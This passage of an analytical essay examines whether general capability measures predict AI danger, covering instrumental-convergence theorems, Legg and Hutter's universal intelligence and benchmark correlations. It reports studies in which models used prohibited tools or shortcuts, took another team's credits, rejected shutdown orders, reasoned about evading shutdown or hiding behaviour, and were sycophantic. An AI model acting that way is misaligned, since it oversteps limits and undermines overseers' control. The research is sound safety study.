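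Experiments have produced strange goals. One program, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doesn't think these simple programs tell us much about language models, which understand instructions far better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

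That refusal is weak evidence because the question was hypothetical. Turner had already responded to this line of thought in his dissertation, arguing that an AI could fully understand what people want and still not do it. The models in PropensityBench nearly always recognised the prohibited tool as off limits, but many used it anyway under pressure. None of this establishes the extreme indifference to human welfare that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires, so Thorstad is right that the informal argument has a gap.

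He has three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem. One is that avoiding shutdown is different from wanting to rule the world, since an AI devoted to saving whales would also have a reason to stay switched on. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Another objection is about counting states. Thorstad imagines adding "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. A sophisticated agent would presumably realise that these states are much the same and treat them like a single shutdown state. If so, the number of states doesn't tell us what an agent will do, and the result about shutdown relied on that number.

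If someone redescribes state A in the fork as four separate states, each with its own random reward, the left branch has four end states and the right has three. Going left is then best for four sevenths of goals, although nothing in the world has changed.

Tarsney's result about survival holds up better here because it doesn't depend on counting states. An agent that stays active can still enter Dreamland tomorrow, so it loses nothing by waiting as long as Dreamland remains available. The case for survival as a convergent subgoal is therefore stronger than the case for any particular percentage of goals.

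The remaining objection is that we learn little about what an agent will do with its actual goals by rearranging them. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. He could commit many other crimes against her, and most rearrangements of his values would favour one of them, but having more crimes to choose from doesn't make him more likely to commit any. His upbringing shaped his values, and training shapes an AI's values too.

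Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random, but he notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne maintain that instrumental convergence suggests AI systems will seek power, and they consider the record of methods for controlling AI goals uninspiring. Whether training will reliably produce safe goals is an empirical question that mathematics can't settle.

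Estimating catastrophic potential requires only the weak claim that staying in operation and gaining resources and information would help an AI achieve a wide range of bad aims. Tarsney's results support this claim reasonably well.

Goal preservation has much less support than the other subgoals on Bostrom's list. Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their goals won't change, so his results don't show that agents would protect their goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that agents have no instrumental reason to do so, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so hasn't failed to do anything its goals require. Bostrom would presumably reply that the agent decides whether to abandon the goal while it still has it. Even if he is wrong, the other subgoals would be enough for the argument about danger.

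### Do language models pursue these subgoals unprompted?

The theorems are about hypothetical agents with arbitrary goals, whereas language models have undergone extensive training and researchers can observe their behavior.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer. Each model worked through ten maintenance tasks in a row, such as setting up a user account with limited permissions. None of the tasks required extra power, though it might have been useful. In the account task, for example, a power-seeking model might also give itself permanent administrator access. Each model repeated the ten tasks ten times under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Another AI model read the records and looked for signs of self-preservation, acquiring unnecessary resources or permissions, making unauthorised changes, and concealment.

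The AI judge flagged 51 tasks (1.8%), and human reviewers agreed about 40 of them. After correction, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases were probably confusion, since it often started the next task on the list without waiting for instructions. The reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge considered harmless, so they could have missed a few cases.

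Low rates could also mean that the test was bad at detecting power-seeking. To check, Azarm and colleagues explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and resist termination, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. A model that rarely seeks power by default can therefore still do so when instructed, which matters for misuse.

Some sets of instructions included a warning that the models would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests. The threat alone didn't increase power-seeking, which was 1% with the threat and 2% without it. It did affect Claude Opus 4.6, which often went back to fix earlier failures and gave the threat as its reason.

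The researchers also sent some models a security alert, with the correct verification code, ordering them to abandon their work. Opus 4.6 rejected it in 60% to 70% of runs, and GPT-5.2 in about 40%. Opus's responses cited a suspected trick by an outsider, while GPT-5.2's called for better proof that the order was genuine. Caution about impostors and a drive for self-preservation can both produce this apparent resistance to shutdown, so the behaviour alone is poor evidence of the motive.

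We learn more about the motive from the command-line jobs that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave to ten models. Each of the seven jobs had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service was about to run out of credits, and the model could take some from another team without the finance department's approval. The table compares versions of the jobs that differed in only one feature.

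| Change to the job | Effect on use of the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Official route blocked | +15.7 percentage points |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 points |
| Rule against the shortcut made vague | +4.8 points |
| Success described as critical | No change |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | −7.6 points |

The last row is the most direct evidence for instrumental reasoning. Only the usefulness of the shortcut changed, while permission stayed the same, and use of the shortcut fell from about 8% to under 1%. In most of the cases the researchers confirmed on review, the model had tried the official route first. That looks more like cutting corners than a plan to gain control, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of strategic planning against the users.

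The models also differed a great deal. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When the official route to the missing credits was blocked, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 had the same reason to take another team's credits. GLM-5.1 took 500, but GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

These experiments show that models sometimes do what is useful for a task even when it breaks a rule. They don't establish full convergence, which would require agents with very different final goals to adopt the same subgoals. The tasks were also short. A model with a few minutes of work has little to gain from building up resources, so low rates here don't rule out much higher rates in projects that last weeks.

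*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested whether more training in pursuing goals makes this behaviour more common. The researchers followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through the later stages of its training. In the final stage, the model practised on problems such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers and reward correct ones. At each of 16 points in training, the researchers gave the model the same 76 scenarios, and an AI judge decided whether its answers contained reasoning about behaviour such as evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour.

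| Point in training | Share of answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | 38.2% |
| 200 steps into reward training | 46.1% |
| End of reward training | 11.8% |

The rate first rose and then fell to less than half its starting value. The exact figures are uncertain because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only about 69% of answers on average. The test also measured what the model wrote rather than what it did with real tools. Even so, the result counts against the prediction that more reward training always produces more of this reasoning.

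### Having a reason and having the ability

These results concern what an agent has reason to do or chooses to do. The argument for a general measure also needs a claim about ability, because an agent can have reason to gain power without knowing how. The original theorem doesn't cover ability because it assumes that the agent acts optimally. In the fork, the agent always knows which way leads to B, C and D.

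Turner and colleagues saw that this could give odd results. Someone buying a lottery ticket could, in principle, pick the winning numbers, so a perfect policy would win, but nobody would say the buyer has the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they therefore define a second kind of power, which depends on the best policy the agent knows.

They illustrate it with a world that has five end states. Three are easy to find. Each of the other two requires one exact action out of an astronomically large number, 1 followed by ten billion zeros. If rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power of the starting position depends on the agent's skill:

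| What the agent knows | End states it can choose between | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | None | 0.50 |
| How to reach the three easy end states | 3 | 0.75 |
| How to reach all five | 5 | 0.83 |

This partly supports the view that competence itself is the danger, since the agent's power grows as it gets better at reaching goals. But suppose an evaluator tests these agents only on ordinary tasks, which all involve the three easy end states. The agent that can reach only those three and the agent that can reach all five both get full marks. If one of the two untested end states is control of a country's electricity grid, the test has missed the most important difference between the agents.

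A test that covered every possible goal in this small world would distinguish the two agents, because only one of them could reach the hidden states. But the average score would understate the difference, because it rises only from 0.75 to 0.83 when an agent learns to reach the two hidden states, however much harm it could do there.

The theorems would still be true if every AI system that excelled at law, chemistry and programming were hopeless at gaining power. Defenders of a general measure therefore need another reason to think that skill at ordinary tasks carries over to gaining power. tailcalled offers one, an argument about shared subtasks, but doesn't prove it, and the attack on Hugging Face was a single incident.

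## Whether simplicity-weighted measures capture the dangerous competence

If a general score fails to show that a model is good at gaining power, a defender of general measures can blame the choice of tasks, saying perhaps that the company should have tested something other than law and chemistry. That defense doesn't work for universal intelligence, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's theoretical measure, because it covers every task that a computer could set. It is therefore a good test of the fourth step in the argument, from broad competence to a measure of it.

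### The formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, summarise intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a sum over environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen so far and picks its next action.
- **μ** is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The rewards define the goal, so the same world with a different goal counts as a different environment.
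- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate and that never pays out more than 1 in total.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of Legg and Hutter's example environments is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess.

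There are infinitely many environments, so the formula can't give them all equal weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. A complicated polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. In an unfamiliar environment, an agent should try simple theories first, and agents that do so score higher under this weighting. Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, because a bit has two possible values.

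Suppose there were only three environments, with these invented complexities and results:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent's reward | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.1125 |
| Small maze | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.0156 |
| Taking over an electricity grid | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.0010 |

The agent scores about 0.129. A second agent that did equally well at the game and the maze, but did not know how to take over the grid, would score about 0.128. A real grid would take far more than 10 bits to describe, so the difference would be much smaller.

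Nobody can calculate the universal intelligence of a real AI model, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Researchers can only approximate the measure or reason about it mathematically.

### How it differs from power

Power, as Turner and colleagues use the term, is also an average, but it describes a state rather than an agent. It averages, over many possible goals, the best results anyone could get from that state.

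| | Universal intelligence | Power |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | An agent | A position in a particular world |
| What varies | The world and the goal | Only the goal |
| Which results count | The agent's own | The best possible |

Catastrophic potential depends on both an agent's universal intelligence and the power its position gives it. A brilliant strategist in a prison cell has high universal intelligence but little power, while a fool who inherits a fortune is in a powerful position but can't make much use of it. So even a perfect measure of universal intelligence would have to be combined with an account of what the agent's situation allows it to do.

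The power-seeking theorems address instrumental convergence by holding one world fixed and identifying what helps with most goals in that world. Universal intelligence also averages over worlds, many of which contain no money, computers or off switch.

### The best case for the measure

Some of the environments in the sum contain money, tools, rivals and guards. If resources were useful in many environments, an agent that never learned to collect them would lose reward in all of those and get a lower score. The evaluator wouldn't need to list the convergent subgoals, because an agent would have to discover them to do well across all environments.

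Legg and Hutter make the general point more cautiously, saying that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. AIXI, Hutter's name for a perfect theoretical agent that no real computer could run, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, gives more credence to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

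The measure also suits an estimate of danger because it tests learning. The agent enters each environment without being told the rules and loses reward while it works them out. Learning speed matters because the substitution argument applies most strongly to fast learners.

Unlike Yudkowsky's definition, universal intelligence also doesn't penalize an agent for using a lot of computation, which brings it closer to a measure of raw impact. Legg and Hutter reject such a penalty because, they argue, if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

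These are reasons to take a high score seriously, but a low score is much weaker evidence of safety. Legg and Hutter note that Deep Blue, the chess computer, would score very low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. A protein model that could help someone design a pathogen would presumably score low for the same reason as Deep Blue. So a low score doesn't rule out danger, at least when a skilled person might be using the system.

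### How much weight complex environments carry

Samuel Alexander thinks the measure gives far too much weight to simple environments. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), he observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100.

According to Legg and Hutter, the best compression programs need about 1.5 bits for each character of English text, and people could manage with about 1 by using their knowledge of language and the world. At 1 bit per character, 100 bits is roughly one sentence, for a reader who already knows English. That is enough to give the rules of the coin game but not the layout of a company's network.

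The first half of Alexander's claim is true, since there are infinitely many environments and only finitely many programs of up to 100 bits. He doesn't prove the second half, which depends on how many environments there are at each level of complexity, because many tiny weights can add up.

Suppose there is one environment at each level, so that level 1 has weight 1/2, level 2 has 1/4, and so on. The levels beyond 20 then carry 1/2²⁰ of the total weight, about a millionth, and the share beyond 100 is negligible. In this case Alexander is right, and his claim would hold even with 20 in place of 100.

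Now suppose the number of environments grows almost as fast as the weight of each one shrinks, so that level *k* as a whole carries 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) of the total weight. The first three levels then carry 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. Each fraction equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), so when the fractions for all levels beyond 100 are added up, everything cancels except 1/101. An agent that failed completely in all of those levels would lose at most 1/101 of the maximum score, or about 1%.

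The real count is closer to the second case. Up to a constant factor, there are 2^(k − K(k)) objects with complexity up to *k*, where K(k) is the complexity of the number *k*. This is a standard result in Kolmogorov complexity, and the usual textbook on the subject is by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi.

There are at least that many because a program of *k* bits can start with the shortest description of *k*, which takes K(k) bits, and use the rest as free data. The description gives the length of the whole program, so the machine can find where the data ends. The remaining k − K(k) bits can be filled in 2^(k − K(k)) ways, each giving a different object. Each object has a weight of about 2^(−k), so their total weight is about 2^(−K(k)).

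This is a lot of weight, because numbers have short descriptions. A bound in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) implies that describing *k* takes at most about log *k* + 2 log log *k* bits, plus a constant, with logarithms to base 2. For *k* = 100, that is about a dozen bits plus the constant. Level *k* therefore gets at least a fixed multiple of 1/(*k*(log *k*)²). The last row of this table shows the result if the weights followed that pattern exactly from level 2 upwards.

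| Weight of level *k* | Share beyond 20 bits | Share beyond 100 bits | Share beyond a million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2^k (one environment per level) | 0.0001% | Practically none | Practically none |
| 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.0001% |
| Proportional to 1/(*k*(log *k*)²) | 16% | 10% | 3% |

The true weights fall off more slowly still. *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2017) analyses the sum of the terms 2^(−K(k)). The level *k* at which the remaining weight drops below 1/2^n grows faster than any computable function of *n*.

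So Alexander is right that environments beyond *some* level of complexity hardly matter, since the weights have a finite total. But the theory doesn't put that level at 100 bits. Depending on the unknown constants, it could be enormously higher, or it could be lower if a few very simple environments have most of the weight.

The figure of 100 also has no meaning until someone chooses a *reference machine*, the programming language for the descriptions. If every program in that language had to begin with the same 100-bit password, every environment would have a complexity above 100, and Alexander's statement would be false. But all the weights would shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of agents would stay the same.

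Shane Legg and Joel Veness provide some evidence from an actual language in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They represented environments as programs in a tiny language with eight basic symbols, plus one they added for random numbers, and generated the programs at random. Each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so simple environments turn up more often without anyone having to calculate their complexity.

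Of 200,000 usable programs, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. These figures somewhat overstate the weight on complex environments, because Legg and Veness threw out programs that couldn't read any input or write any output, and because a long program may have a shorter equivalent. They found programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting, but by 30 symbols many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to them. At a little over three bits per symbol, 30 symbols is about 100 bits, so environments around Alexander's limit are not all trivial.

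Alexander's own proposal compares two agents through an imaginary election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward there. The versions he prefers go to the opposite extreme from simplicity weighting. No finite group of environments can decide the result, so the votes of all environments below 100 bits have no effect. But mathematicians have proved that nobody can write down an explicit example of the vote-counting rule these versions require, so an evaluator can't use them.

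The total weight on complex environments matters less for estimating danger than what those environments contain. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that is extremely complex but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Even if a tenth of the weight were on environments with more than 100 bits of complexity, very little of that tenth might be on ones where an agent could gain power over anyone.

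### Simple worlds with nothing to acquire

However often a player wins the coin game, they can't use their winnings to get better guesses, extra turns or influence over the person tossing the coins. Another of Legg and Hutter's environments rewards the agent whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time, so the best strategy is to alternate between "up" and "down" forever. Neither environment includes anyone who could switch the agent off.

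A third environment, a playground slide, comes closer to testing investment. The agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a large one. Rewards halve with every turn. Over two turns, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice, so an agent that looks only one turn ahead will do badly. The slide tests whether an agent will give up a small reward now for a larger one later, which building up resources requires. But the agent ends up back at the bottom, no better placed than before.

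Apart from gathering information, convergent subgoals are mostly of little use in environments like these. Even in the coin game, the agent has to find out whether the coins are biased, and an agent that never experiments will do poorly in many simple environments. Universal intelligence is therefore quite a good test of one part of what Bostrom called cognitive enhancement.

The measure can't test goal preservation. In the formula, the agent is a fixed rule that stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions, observations and rewards. Nothing that happens in the environment can rewrite the rule, so the agent has no reason to prevent changes to its goal, however complex the environment is. For the same reason, the agent can't improve its own programming, so the measure also leaves out Bostrom's superpower of intelligence amplification.

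An environment can represent death by giving no reward from some point on, but it may still not test self-preservation well. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each and asks "Yes or No?". He hands over the note if the player says "Yes" and otherwise keeps it. An intelligent player soon learns to answer "Yes" every time. On the thirteenth round, without warning, he shoots anyone who says "Yes". Legg and Hutter consider "Yes" the intelligent answer even then, because nothing the player has seen suggests otherwise. To test skill at staying alive, an environment has to include clues about the danger and ways to avoid it, which make its description longer.

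Simplicity-weighted measures have an even bigger gap when it comes to other agents. Shevlane and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities includes persuasion, deception and political strategy, all of which involve other agents. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) discusses an earlier design for a practical test that filled its environments with agents chosen by simplicity weighting. These agents were so crude that the researchers found it very difficult to get any social behaviour from them.

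Researchers gave a simplified version of that test to people and to learning programs. The player moved between a few cells while one character, "Good", left rewards behind it and another, "Evil", left penalties. Both characters followed fixed, repeating routes. People scored about the same as Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring in each situation.

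A test that can't distinguish humans from Q-learning programs misses most of what let humans dominate the planet. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether humans might have no more universal intelligence than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

Legg and Veness dispute how much we can conclude about the formula from the result. They point out that the simplified test used random patterns in tiny spaces, which suit algorithms better than people, and that it didn't draw its environments from the full range of possible programs. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how humans would do on a more faithful version.

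Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe one way to make the measure more demanding, called the Darwin-Wallace distribution. It starts with very simple agents in random environments, replaces those that earn little reward, and repeats this for many generations. An agent that joins a later generation should need real social skill. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (Halmes, 2013) criticises the very high weight on the simplest problems and reports a proposal to set a minimum complexity.

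Either change could bring a test closer to the skills that matter for catastrophe. But somebody would have to decide how many generations to run or where to set the minimum. Universal intelligence was attractive mainly because it seemed to need no such judgement about which tasks are important.

### Choosing the reference machine

The choice of reference machine already builds a judgement of this kind into the measure. Legg and Veness point out that a language built around lists would give short descriptions, and so high weights, to environments that involve lists. A language built around logical rules would favour logical puzzles.

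The choice of reference machine has only a limited effect on measured complexity. A translator program can convert descriptions from one machine's language to another's, so the complexity of any object changes by at most the length of the translator. This bound doesn't support Halmes's conclusion that another machine would give the same intelligence scores, because an environment's weight depends exponentially on the length of its description. If a change of machine shortens that description by 20 bits, the environment's weight increases about a million times.

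*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a poor choice of machine can produce what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. The results apply to any *universal prior*, a set of weights that gives every computable environment a positive weight and adds up to no more than 1.

A dogmatic prior can be built from any policy that a computer could carry out, such as always doing nothing. The prior puts nearly all its weight on an environment that works normally as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives no reward ever again after a single departure from it.

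Suppose AIXI starts out 99% confident that it is in the punishing environment. If it departs from the policy, it expects a 99% chance of no reward and a 1% chance of at most 1, the maximum reward, so its expected reward is no more than 0.01. It will obey as long as it expects more than that from obeying. It will also never find out that it was wrong, because the punishing environment looks exactly like a normal one to an agent that never disobeys.

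This has serious consequences for the intelligence measure:

- **The ideal agent can score near the bottom.** If AIXI uses a dogmatic prior that favours a terrible policy, it will score close to the minimum on the ordinary measure.
- **Someone can also rig the measure against an ordinary AIXI.** Suppose AIXI's first action would be "left". Put 99.9% of the weight on an environment that pays nothing forever after "left" and the maximum after anything else. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.
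- **Any computable policy can score near the top.** For each one there is a set of weights under which it comes as close as anyone likes to the highest possible score. Doing nothing at all can be almost the most intelligent policy.

An agent that never acts is about as harmless as an agent can be. So without a fixed reference machine, we can't infer anything about an agent's danger from its score, whether high or low.

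Defenders can reply that nobody would choose such a strange machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their examples should count as unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already suggested using only simple machines, and expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness add that very powerful agents would do well on any machine if they could practise on sample environments before the test. With practice, AIXI could discover that "left" was a bad first move.

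The results from Legg and Veness's tiny language support this reply. They tested six agents, from one that acted at random to a rough approximation of AIXI. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents finished in the order the researchers expected. The order stayed much the same when they made small changes to the machine, such as enlarging the set of symbols. In shorter trials, the AIXI approximation did worse relative to the other agents because it was slow to learn. Legg and Veness call this only one data point, but it was the first and only machine they tried, so they hadn't picked it for its good results.

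However, it has proved hard to say what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to identify natural machines by how easily they can simulate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

Requiring short translators might not exclude the bad machines either. Leike and Hutter calculate that if the dogmatic agent departs from its favoured policy only when following it would yield an expected reward below a thousandth of the maximum, its machine could run ordinary descriptions with a translator of 10 bits. The translator in the other direction gets longer as the favoured policy gets more complex, but doing nothing is a very simple policy, so that translator could be short too.

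An evaluator interested in catastrophe could use this flexibility. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that the measure becomes a kind of simulated reality in which likely challenges count for more. A machine with built-in descriptions of banks, computer networks and security guards would give far more weight to environments where an agent can gain power. The measure would then capture dangerous competence much better, but only because the evaluator had decided which parts of the world matter for danger, much as Shevlane and colleagues did when they wrote their list.

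### Predicting a skill without testing it

Universal intelligence barely includes skill at gaining power, because it gives little weight to dangerous environments, and the simple ones contain no power to gain. But even a score based entirely on simple environments could predict that skill, if doing well in them depends on the same underlying ability as gaining power in complex ones. An eye chart doesn't test driving, for example, but someone who can't read its large letters probably can't read road signs either, because both depend on eyesight.

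Giving a dangerous task some weight in a general score doesn't guarantee that the score will predict skill at that task, either. Suppose hacking makes up 10% of the score. A model that gets 90 on everything else and 0 on hacking scores 81 overall, while one that gets 60 on everything else and 100 on hacking scores 64, so the better hacker ranks second. A test made up entirely of puzzles might predict hacking ability better, if the models that were better at the puzzles also tended to be better at hacking.

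Among humans, abstract tests do predict performance on other tasks. Raven's matrices, a well-known intelligence test, asks people to choose the shape that continues a sequence. Few jobs involve this task, but psychologists regard the test as one of the best indicators of general mental ability. Legg and Hutter note that intelligence tests predict school and university performance well.

Tests based on algorithmic complexity seem to draw on the same ability. In one, the C-test, a typical easy question is to find the next letter after a, d, g, j (the answer is m). The designers rate the difficulty of each question by a computable variant of Kolmogorov complexity. Halmes reports that people's scores on the C-test were closely related to their IQs.

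Logan Zoellner traced general ability to a preference for simple explanations. If Zoellner is right, a measure that rewards this preference directly rewards the source of general ability, and an agent that scores well on it should also be able to learn how banks and computer networks work. tailcalled's shared-subtasks view gives less reason for confidence, because an agent could master the methods that come up in coin games and slides without having any of those it would need to win allies or hide from the police.

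Findings about humans may not hold for machines. Legg and Hutter share Bostrom's worry that a computer could do well on an IQ test by using a separate program for each kind of question. Intelligence tests work for people partly because people aren't built that way. In the test with Good and Evil, the same score meant one thing for a person and another for Q-learning, which shows that comparing very different kinds of agent can be badly misleading.

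Language models resemble one another much more than a person resembles Q-learning. They learn from similar text by similar methods, so it is more plausible that one underlying ability affects many of their skills. But developers can remove particular kinds of knowledge, which weakens any such connection. Measuring the strength of the connection requires results from many models on both general tests and dangerous tasks, because the formula doesn't determine it.

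## Whether dangerous skills rise with general capability across models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *Safetywashing*, though for a different purpose. They suspected that some tests of AI "safety" mostly measured general ability, which would let a company train a larger model, watch its safety scores rise and advertise the result as progress on safety. To check, they compared dozens of language models' scores on safety tests with the same models' scores on tests of general ability. One of the safety tests was WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

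### One number from twelve tests

The researchers first calculated a general score for each model. They chose 12 common tests, including MMLU, medical exam questions, school mathematics and puzzles about everyday situations. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled the columns to have the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a standard method, to find the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. A model's general score was its value on this component.

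How much a single number can capture depends on how closely the tests agree. If every pair of the 12 tests had the same correlation *r*, the first component would capture this share of the variation between models:

share = (1 + 11*r*)/12

Unrelated tests would give about 8%, and perfectly correlated tests would give 100%. The average correlation between Ren and colleagues' tests was 0.675, for which the formula gives 70%. The actual figure was 70.8% for 26 chat models and 78.3% for 27 base models, which haven't had the training that turns a model into an assistant.

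Ren and colleagues then compared the general score with each safety test using rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models on the two measures. They scored every safety test so that a higher result meant a safer model. On WMDP, more correct answers therefore gave a *lower* score.

| Safety test (higher means safer) | Correlation with general score |
|---|---|
| WMDP biology | −0.875 |
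| WMDP cybersecurity | −0.860 |
| WMDP chemistry | −0.811 |
| Sycophancy | −0.668 |
| MACHIAVELLI | −0.499 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.314 |

The minus signs on the WMDP rows mean that models with higher general scores knew *more* about hazardous subjects. They would have been plus signs if the researchers had used the percentage of correct answers as the score.

These correlations are very high. The general score captures 70.8% of the variation in the 12 tests that make it up, so a typical test correlates with it at about 0.84 (the square root of 0.708). WMDP correlates with the score about as strongly, even though it was not one of those tests. In 2024, an evaluator who knew a chat model's general score could have made a good guess at how much hazardous knowledge it had.

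That is good evidence that dangerous skills and general capability move together, at least where knowledge is concerned. But most of the 12 general tests are multiple-choice exams like WMDP, so some of the agreement may come from exam technique, which O'Brien and colleagues found can raise a WMDP score considerably. The comparison also doesn't show what happens in models whose developers have used unlearning or data filtering to break the link on purpose.

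The lower rows of the table are about behaviour. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, got worse as models became more capable. More capable models also did somewhat worse on MACHIAVELLI, which records how much a model seeks power and harms other characters in text adventure games. Ren and colleagues call this correlation of 0.499 low, although their own cut-off for a low correlation is 0.40. They also point out that the scores barely differed between models. In PropensityBench, by contrast, general ability hardly predicted whether a model would use the prohibited tool. How closely bad behaviour follows ability seems to depend a lot on the behaviour tested.

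In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models, released over 41 months, in chemistry and biology. They measured what each model knew, how well it resisted another AI model's repeated attempts to persuade it to help, and how useful its answers were to an attacker once it gave in. Knowledge rose within all four model families. Resistance changed in different directions across families, while the usefulness of the harmful answers stayed within a range of about nine points and did not fall.

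The correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, and Jin and colleagues decline to combine them into one score. Their AI judge also gave scores about 20 points higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale, so they use it only to rank models. A defender of a general measure would predict the rise in knowledge. But someone trying to misuse a commercial chatbot also has to get past its resistance, which doesn't consistently rise or fall in newer models.

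### Why one number fits so well

Later analyses of newer models also found a strong general factor. Epoch AI, a research group that collects test results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across all pairs of 17 general tests. The median was 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds. A model's coding results therefore predict its mathematics results almost as well as another mathematics test would.

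Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to a larger collection of benchmark scores. The first component captured about half of the variation, less than in Ren and colleagues' data, and models with more of it tended to do better on every test. The second component was much weaker and barely distinguishable from noise. It separated models that were good at using computers and carrying out tasks from models that were better at vision and advanced mathematics. This is the "Claudiness" of the title, and the five models with the most of it were all Anthropic's.

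The post offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own training, but they rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to train them. Test scores would look nearly the same in both worlds. The post treats Anthropic's strength in agentic coding, without matching strength in advanced mathematics, as slight evidence for the contingent world.

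An evaluator would want to know whether dangerous skills rise with general capability in any case or only when training teaches them. In the first case, a deep world, a model that gets better at law and programming also gets better at planning an attack, whether or not anyone wants it to. Zoellner's theory that general ability comes from a preference for simple explanations suggests that we live in a deep world. In a contingent world, a dangerous skill rises with the others only if something in ordinary training teaches it. Customers pay for better programming, and learning to program teaches a model a good deal about hacking, but few customers pay for expertise in nerve agents. A government that wanted only that expertise could pay to train a model in it without training the other skills.

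The general factor is also a property of a group of models, so it can change when the group changes. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which analyses 39 models and 14 tests over time, stresses that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, rather than how many abilities someone has. If developers began to specialise their models, these correlations would weaken even if every model kept improving at everything.

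Whether skills appear to rise together also depends on the choice of tests. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three separate factors in language models' results (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another from the same year found only one. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that don't cover enough kinds of ability. This is a serious limit when assessing catastrophic risk, because a collection without a test of deception can't show whether deception rises with other abilities.

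### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

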